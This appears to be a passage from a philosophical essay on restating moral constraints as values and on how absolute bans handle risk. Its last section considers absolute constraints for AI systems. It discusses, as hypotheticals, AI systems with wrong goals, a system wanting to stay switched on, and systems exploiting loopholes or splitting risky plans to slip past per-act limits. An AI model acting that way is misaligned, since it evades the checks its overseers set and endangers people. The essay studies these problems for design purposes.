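In his later paper, Portmore notes that giving lexical priority to the aim of not performing a certain act would give the same verdicts as a side constraint. The promise case shows that this depends on how the aim is stated. If the agent's first priority is to break as few promises as possible over its lifetime, it breaks today's promise. If its first priority is instead not to break a promise now, it keeps today's promise, but its ranking changes every day because "now" refers to a different day.

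The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a more general procedure, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. Like Skalse and Abate's reward for permitted actions, this procedure requires knowing which acts are permitted before specifying what to maximise.

Brown proves that the procedure has limits. He represents a moral theory as a function that takes an agent and a finite set of possible worlds to choose from, and returns the worlds that the agent may choose. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the permitted options are always the best ones available. This holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

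- Agent neutrality: from the same options, every agent may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice has at least one permitted option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

Brown ranks world x as at least as good as world y if x is permitted when they are the only two available. If x were strictly better than z, z at least as good as y, and y at least as good as x, the ranking would be circular. Dominance would then make all three worlds wrong in a choice among them, which would be a moral dilemma.

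Side constraints violate agent neutrality. Suppose only Ann breaks a promise in one world and only Ben does in another. Ann may choose only the world where Ben breaks his promise, and Ben may choose only the world where Ann breaks hers. Absolute bans also create moral dilemmas whenever every option violates a ban, as with the empty menu. Slack can violate dominance, as it did when closing Slow made the delivery vehicle switch from Medium to Quick.

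Agent-relative value seems to offer a way around agent neutrality, since one could rank pairs of a world and an agent. Brown objects that no choice depends on how one agent's pairs compare with another's, so if one such ranking fits a theory, many do. There is then no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise, which counts against the claim that all moral theories share one aim. The objection matters less to a designer, who needs only a ranking that works for the agent she is building.

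Dilemmas are harder to accommodate. Dreier replies that theories which allow them are implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others accept a circular ranking, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Every option is then worse than some other, so all three are wrong. This doesn't work for the promise case, which has only two options, because each would have to be better than the other.

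### The reason an act is wrong

Dreier thinks that if the restated theory gives the same verdict as the original on every possible act, there is nothing left to disagree about. The two theories would be like the same temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. His best argument is that people have no clear idea of a good outcome apart from their idea of what to choose. Schroeder recounts Dreier's example in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. One person says that equality makes an outcome good, and another says only that it helps to make the act right. If equality has the same effect on their choices, it is hard to say what they disagree about.

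But the method works in other directions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could restate utilitarianism as a theory about respect, by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. So the fact that a theory can be restated in terms of outcomes doesn't show that it was about outcomes all along.

Theories that agree on every act can still disagree about why an act is wrong. Suppose someone believes that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills the greatest happiness. She agrees with a utilitarian about every act. If she came to believe that God wills cruelty, she would have to call cruelty right, and the utilitarian would not.

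Defenders of side constraints think that restating them as values gets the explanation backwards, since they hold that a broken promise is bad because breaking it is wrong. Kamm bases constraints on people's inviolability, their status as people whom others may not treat in certain ways. Schroeder explains that an act can cause or prevent a violation but can't change whether a person is inviolable, so assigning a negative value to violations isn't the same as valuing inviolability. He adds that the values are hard to believe, because reproducing an absolute ban on lying would require each person to treat her own lie now as infinitely worse than anyone else's lies, or even her own lies tomorrow.

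Portmore gives the strongest case on the other side. He argues that even people who believe in side constraints must accept that agents should have certain aims. Otherwise they can't explain why someone who rightly breaks a small promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, or why she should save a life when no constraint is at stake. He thinks that once agents have these aims, with suitable weights, and a duty to pursue them, adding side constraints doesn't change the verdicts.

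Portmore also denies that his theory has to explain the ban on killing by a selfish wish to keep one's hands clean, a charge made by Christopher Howard. On Portmore's account, people's value calls for respect, respect gives agents the aim of not treating anyone as a mere means, and that aim determines how they should rank outcomes. So the victim's value is still the ultimate reason the killing is wrong.

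This answers Howard's charge, but it relies on claims that many defenders of side constraints won't accept. Portmore has to reject Kant's claim that people have a worth that nothing can outweigh, and he accepts that killing one person can be right if it prevents enough murders. For someone who already believes in thresholds, his theory is simpler than one with separate constraints. Someone who believes in an absolute ban could reproduce the ban with lexical priority, but would probably explain it by saying that no aim could justify the act.

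A third group consequentialises for practical reasons, without claiming that the result explains anything. Seth Lazar does so to apply decision theory to agents with imperfect information. Verdicts about known outcomes establish only how those outcomes rank, but decision theory also requires the size of the differences between them. In the killing case, penalties of 10 and 10 million both lead the agent to refuse when it knows the act will kill someone, but they can lead to different choices when it is unsure.

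## Absolute prohibitions when outcomes are uncertain

A ban on killing is easy to apply when an agent knows which of its acts would kill someone, but usually it knows only that an act might. A driver can't rule out hitting a pedestrian, and a judge can't rule out convicting an innocent person, so anyone who thinks these acts are absolutely forbidden has to say how much risk of them is acceptable. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) argues that absolutists have no good answer. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the argument to every theory that gives one kind of reason strict priority over another.

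### Three answers about risk

Suppose an act has a probability p of breaking an absolute ban, and would also do a great deal of good. Huemer considers three positions:

- Zero risk tolerance: the ban applies whenever p is above 0.
- Maximal risk tolerance: the ban applies only when p is 1.
- A risk threshold: the ban applies when p is above some figure t between 0 and 1.

Zero tolerance forbids any act that might violate the prohibition, which rules out nearly everything. Anyone may have forgotten a promise, so going for a walk might break one, and so might staying at home. If breaking promises is absolutely prohibited, every act is therefore wrong. Maximal tolerance forbids only acts that are certain to violate the prohibition. A ban on killing innocent people would then almost never apply, because people are almost never certain that an act will kill one.

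A threshold leads to conflicting verdicts, even though it looks like common sense. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* discusses at length Jackson and Smith's example of two skiers heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless the agent shoots him. The agent believes she should kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. She can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

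Suppose she has to be 95% sure that a shot is permissible, and she is 96% sure that each skier is an attacker, so each shot passes the test on its own. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that both skiers are attackers is 0.96 · 0.96 = 92.16%, so shooting both fails. She may therefore take each shot whether or not she takes the other, but she may not take both.

Huemer thinks this violates an obvious principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not the agent does the other, doing both is appropriate. Cutting either the red wire or the blue wire might make a bomb safe, while cutting both sets it off. This isn't a counterexample, because cutting one wire is appropriate only if the agent leaves the other alone. The skiers' fates don't interact in this way.

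Jackson and Smith add that the agent may be a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. A threshold on single acts then forbids shooting them with one bullet but permits using two, although the same people die either way.

On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer restates the case with two defendants who are each 96% likely to be guilty. Convicting both carries a 7.84% chance of punishing at least one innocent person. He is arguing against the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that knowingly punishing the innocent is always unjust. Any working criminal justice system is practically certain to punish innocent people sometimes, and the people who run it know this.

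One reader replied that knowingly punishing an innocent person is different from knowing that some of the people one has punished are innocent, just as a sensible person knows that some of her beliefs are false without knowingly believing anything false. This answers the objection to Anscombe's wording, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence against a particular defendant must be, which was the purpose of the threshold.

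Other absolutists ban only intentional harm, reasoning that people can at least be sure of their own intentions. Huemer answers that someone can intentionally harm a person who may or may not be innocent, so the same question arises. A ban only on aiming to harm the innocent as such would excuse a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy and doesn't care whether the inhabitants are civilians.

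Huemer concludes that no reason has infinite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p · W. This is again a penalty per violation, so a large enough benefit justifies even a killing that is sure to happen. The absolutist replies try to avoid that result, but each gives up something else.

### Strict priority without continuity

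*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) applies Hausner's lexicographic lists of utilities to moral choices. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates the idea by assigning a death the value (−1, 0) and a headache the value (0, −1), so that no number of headaches is as bad as one certain death. Such a ranking violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory but satisfies independence.

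This removes the conflict over the skiers, because there is no threshold for the combined act to cross. With innocent deaths in the first entry, shooting one skier scores −0.04, shooting both scores −0.08 and shooting neither scores 0, so the agent shoots neither, whether it has one bullet or two.

But whenever a safer act is available, the agent is as cautious as it would be under zero tolerance. Driving to a pharmacy for a friend's headache tablets has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, which is enough to forbid the trip. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes Shelly Kagan, who describes such agents as having to stay "huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

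In a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that the lexicographic rule meets a list of conditions that critics say absolutism can't meet. The conditions include permitting some risky acts, forbidding some acts that aren't certain to violate a constraint, and giving equivalent acts the same verdict however they are described. He also shows that a theory that bans acts solely for their own riskiness can't meet the whole list. Such a theory needs a risk threshold, so acts that are each permissible can combine into a forbidden one. If the only two options both exceed the threshold, the theory forbids both, even when one is plainly less wrong.

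The positive result is weaker than it sounds. A theory counts as permitting some risk if it allows a risky act in even one case, and the lexicographic rule allows one whenever every alternative is at least as dangerous. The rule still forbids the drive to the pharmacy, because staying home is safer. Lee-Stronach grants that the hierarchy is extremely strict, but defends it by arguing that doing good has moral value only if the agent respects other people. This explains well why the happiness of a whole society can't justify torturing a child, but it is harder to see why a 1 in 10 million risk to a stranger should cancel the value of curing a headache.

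### Ignoring negligible risks

Lee-Stronach's earlier paper therefore also lets the agent ignore very improbable outcomes. Martin Smith builds this into the decision rule, which discards outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities and then compares the lists. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, the drive to the pharmacy counts as safe, so the agent gets the friend her tablets.

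But as Smith shows, what counts as negligible depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose there are 10 million identical pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the agent may ignore all ten. If every pill counts separately, every outcome is negligible, including the harmless ones, so the agent has no outcomes left to evaluate.

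Lee-Stronach's remedy is to compare each outcome with the likeliest one, so that the agent can never dismiss them all as negligible. Smith objects that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the answer. He proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by its abnormality instead of its probability. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, such as brake failure or somebody running into the road. Drawing a poisoned pill at random needs none, however many pills there are. The agent may therefore drive to the pharmacy but may not hand over a pill, even if only one in a billion is poisoned.

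Abnormality also combines differently from probability. To explain why A or B happened, we need to explain only one of them, so "A or B" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If a wrongful conviction would be abnormal in each of two trials, a wrongful conviction in at least one of them would still be abnormal. The judge may then convict in both cases, which avoids the combination problem.

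The drawback is that the same holds for a million trials, where some wrongful conviction is almost certain. Smith concedes that his account can treat a highly probable outcome as negligible, and calls this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and adds that agents are permitted, but not obliged, to ignore negligible outcomes. Neither point removes the difficulty, because the feature that makes a combination of safe acts safe also makes a near-certain outcome negligible.

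The version with a probability threshold violates independence as well as continuity. Suppose a longer drive has a 1 in a million chance of killing someone. That is above the threshold, so the agent doesn't drive and lets her friend's headache run its course. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the headache will pass before she has to leave, in which case she stays at home whether or not she planned to drive. Planning to drive if necessary then has only a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a death. That is below the threshold, so she now prefers the plan that includes the drive.

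### Capping the benefits

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism while keeping all the axioms of orthodox expected utility theory. They do this by putting a ceiling on the total value of lesser goods. Suppose preventing one headache counts for 1, preventing a second counts for 1/2, a third for 1/4, and so on, so that the total never reaches 2. If a death counts for 200, preventing any number of headaches can't justify a certain death, or any risk of death above 1%, but preventing even one headache can justify a small enough risk.

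This is the only reply that preserves an absolute ban under certainty and that a scalar reward could express, if the state records how much good the agent has already done or prevented. But the record affects choices where it seems irrelevant. Barrington imagines a man whose arrival at work will save 5 million lives whichever of two cars he takes. Taking one of the cars would save one more life but cost a dollar more. If the value of lives saved is close to its ceiling, the extra life is worth less than the dollar. Barrington needs the ceiling on lives because his absolutist ranks not killing above saving lives, and saving lives above money. With headaches alone the result is less shocking, but one person's headache still matters less because other people have headaches too.

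### Thresholds for separate choices

Critics call any particular figure for the threshold arbitrary, and Tarsney defends the threshold by trying to derive one from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

In his example, a man with a ticket to a big game may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as +∞ and breaking one as −∞. If he made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Suppose the chance that he promised is one half.

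| Chance of a value of at least | 5 | 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, so he should paint. If the chance of a promise falls to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching 20 and painting only 49%, so neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore a 50% chance of a promise. If his team also has a one-in-three chance of losing, and a loss would make the game worse than painting, the threshold drops to 40%.

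The derivation assumes that compliance is infinitely good, which fits a duty to keep promises better than a prohibition on killing. Taking Slow instead of Fast achieves nothing of infinite value. Suppose Slow is worth 4, and Fast is worth 10 unless it kills someone. Unless Fast is certain to kill, it has some chance of reaching 10 and Slow has none, so Slow does not dominate. Tarsney notes that enough background uncertainty about the value of one's options can remove the need for this assumption and bring the threshold close to zero. He also admits that a threshold of one half is far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and presents it as a minimum to which absolutists can add.

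In the skier case, Tarsney argues that a threshold applies only to single choices, because he takes constraints to be time-relative. Shooting both skiers is therefore permissible if shooting each one is. On his view, this holds even if the agent shoots both with one bullet, as long as she could have shot either alone, because she still faces two choices and carries them out with one movement.

If she can only shoot both or neither, however, there is a single choice with a 7.84% risk, and she may not shoot. Whether she may kill the two men thus depends on whether she could have killed just one of them. Tarsney accepts this as a real cost and argues that every absolutist must pay something similar. He starts from a person who may run a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten people, and changes the case a little at a time:

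1. A thousand people each do this separately.
2. One person does it a thousand times in her life.
3. She does all thousand at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
4. She presses one master button that has the same effect.
5. Only the master button exists.
6. The risks are linked, so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
7. She knows their names.

At the last step, the agent kills ten people for certain to save 10,000. An absolutist must forbid this, so he has to stop at some step. Stopping at the sixth looks odd, because before that step there was already a 99.996% chance that at least one innocent person would die, and ten deaths were expected. Tarsney thinks the fifth step is the least implausible place to stop.

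A fixed threshold violates independence, as does a limit on average harm. Dominance is incomplete, since it leaves many pairs of options unranked, but it satisfies independence because adding the same third possibility to both options never changes which one dominates. A threshold and dominance can therefore disagree. Suppose the man is 60% sure he promised, but a coin toss may cancel both the game and the painting. The plan to go to the game now has only a 30% chance of breaking a promise, well under the threshold of one half, yet the plan to paint still dominates it. Tarsney's argument supports a threshold in simple choices, but not as a general rule.

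### A limit on total risk

The agent could instead limit the total risk she runs over her whole life. If the limit is 5%, she may shoot one skier, which uses four percentage points, but not both. The two-rights principle survives, because shooting the second skier is now permissible only if she does not shoot the first. Dividing a risk between two bullets also doesn't make it permissible, because both count toward the same limit.

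Such a limit has the form of an expected-cost constraint. The expected number of violations in a life is the sum of the risks of its acts, however one divides them up. For the skiers it is 0.08, slightly more than the 7.84% chance of at least one violation. Limiting the expected number is therefore a little stricter than limiting the chance of any violation to the same value.

A risk allowance has the same drawbacks as expected-cost constraints. As with the yearly allowance of broken promises, an agent who has some left near the end has a reason to use it. With two percentage points left, she can't choose a 4% risk outright, but she can toss a coin to decide whether to take it, which brings the overall risk down to 2%. Once she has used up the allowance, she is back at zero tolerance and can't drive to the pharmacy, because driving carries some risk.

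Huemer objects that the limit on total risk is unworkable for institutions. Suppose the limit is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, 0.005%. At that risk, a thousand convictions would use up the allowance, and a million would punish about 50 innocent people. If each juror has her own allowance instead, the standard of proof depends on who sits on the jury. A juror who has already convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99% certainty in her next case, while one who has never convicted anyone would need 95%. Tarsney makes the same complaint about an agent who may not take a risk because she has used up her "moral risk budget".

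A limit on the risk to each possible victim avoids this. A court system may be certain to punish someone innocent while exposing each citizen to very little risk, and the two skiers can each face a 4% risk under a 5% limit. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war in any of three ways, with a limit of 10% per person. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian. He can bomb a building whose 500 occupants are all civilians with probability 10% and all combatants otherwise. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The limit forbids only shooting the one man. Choosing the city at random satisfies the limit in the same way that the coin did for the delivery vehicle, by spreading the risk of a harm that is sure to happen until no one's risk exceeds the limit.

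### Rounding expected violations

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) also starts from two separate values, one for duties and one for everything else. The agent calculates each act's expected duty violation, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and uses ordinary expected value to choose between acts that tie. If the delivery vehicle rounds the risk of harm to the nearest 5 percentage points, Fast counts as 5% and Medium and Slow both count as 0%. The vehicle then takes Medium if 3 extra units of reward are worth more than the added 1% risk.

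Rounding expected deaths has two advantages over ignoring small probabilities. First, an agent who ignores small probabilities can't distinguish a tiny risk of killing one person from the same risk of killing a billion, whereas with rounding, only the first risk counts as zero. Second, an agent who rounds breaks ties with the unrounded values, so it still prefers the safer of two cars when both are safe enough. If every option is dangerous, rounding usually removes minute differences in risk, so the agent can choose based on large benefits. Under strict priority, any difference in risk would override those benefits.

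Barrington's thesis uses a cut-off instead. In each choice, the agent discards every act whose expected harm exceeds the cut-off and maximises expected value among the rest. If a killing is valued at −10 million and the cut-off is −1,000, the agent may run at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person, and about a 1 in 80 trillion risk of killing everyone on Earth. Barrington accepts that the rule violates independence, and leaves open what the agent should do when every act exceeds the cut-off.

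His revolver case shows how rounding breaks independence. Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with exactly one chamber loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill, but no absolute duty to save lives. Suppose that pulling the trigger would save 1,000 lives, but only if the loaded chamber is the one about to fire.

| | Loaded chamber (1%) | Empty chamber (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | Ronnie kills Amber | Amber gets a fright |
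| Don't pull | 1,000 people die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, he would have to refrain from pulling the trigger, because no number of lives saved justifies a certain killing. If he knew it was empty, he would also refrain, since pulling would only frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, so expected value decides. Pulling the trigger saves ten lives on average, so he ought to do it, even though he ought to refrain whether he knew the chamber was loaded or knew it was empty. This violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom.

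Barrington finds the result reasonable. If Ronnie knows the chamber is loaded, he has a duty not to pull the trigger, and if he knows it is empty, pulling has no benefit. Pulling is both permitted and beneficial only when he is uncertain. But if Ronnie could look into the cylinder before deciding, he would never pull, and ten more people would die on average. He therefore has a reason not to look, and an absolute ban on killing should hardly give someone a motive to avoid finding out whether he is about to kill.

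Rounding also faces the combination problem. If an act sure to kill someone were divided into 100 steps with a 1% risk each, the risk would round to zero at every step. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has already taken some risk, which turns the rule into a version of the lifetime limit.

If the ban on killing innocents is the only absolute duty and saving lives is an ordinary benefit, the verdicts on the skiers differ as follows.

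| Rule | One skier | Both skiers | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Don't shoot | Don't shoot | Continuity |
| 5% limit per act, or rounding to the nearest 10 points | Shoot | Shoot with two bullets, not with one | Independence |
| 5% limit on total risk | Shoot | Shoot only one | Independence |
| 5% limit per possible victim | Shoot | Shoot both | Independence |
| Capped benefits | Depends on the values | Depends on the values | Neither |

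### Absolute constraints for AI systems

Barrington proposes his rule for advanced AI systems, regardless of which moral theory is true. His main argument is about systems whose goals people can't inspect. If such a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, either its designers would really want that or, far more likely, the system has the wrong goals. A ban on mass killing would therefore improve its behaviour in almost every case where the ban made a difference.

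He claims that prohibitions have further benefits. A system that maximises welfare might replace humanity with beings who turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Designers could teach it that humans are worth more, but a capable learner may discover that this is false, or draw strange conclusions from it. A duty not to kill would rule out the replacement without relying on a false belief. A ban would also keep a system that learns by trial and error from trying catastrophic actions. And a system could prefer to stay switched on while having a duty not to interfere with its off switch, so designers wouldn't have to make it exactly indifferent to being shut down.

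Barrington describes two ways to train such a system. The first is a reward that depends on an act's risk as well as its result. It would punish a medical system for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. The second uses two modules, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks those with too much risk. He admits that both are harder than ordinary training, partly because the system has to learn the probabilities before it can learn which risks are unacceptable.

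Many writers on AI safety expect advanced agents to become expected-value maximisers, because an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory can end up with less than it could have had. Barrington considers two objections of this kind. The first is that an absolutist agent is irrational. He replies that an absolutist doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone, so a worse outcome doesn't prove a mistake. The second is that training will wear the constraints away. He replies that neither design rewards breaking them. In the first design, a forbidden act lowers the reward however much good it does. In the second, a vetoer can block the maximiser's proposals, and the maximiser learns that proposals the vetoer will block are worth nothing.

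The first answer covers losses of ordinary value but not sequences that lead to more killing, which are worse by the absolutist's own standard. The second answer is right that nothing leads these systems to maximise the value of outcomes. But the first system still maximises an expected sum of rewards so, like the agent with conflicting promises, it may accept one punished act now to avoid several later.

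Both designs also judge acts one at a time, so training can favour dividing a dangerous plan into parts. If the limit is 1% per act, 69 permitted acts that each carry an independent 1% risk have about an even chance of killing someone. Barrington expects such a system to look for loopholes and therefore asks for precisely specified duties. His example is a system that is forbidden to kill people but makes them so miserable that they kill themselves. Even a perfect definition of killing, however, would not stop a system from dividing up the risk. To prevent that, the vetoer would have to keep a running total of the risks the system has taken, and someone would have to set a limit on that total.
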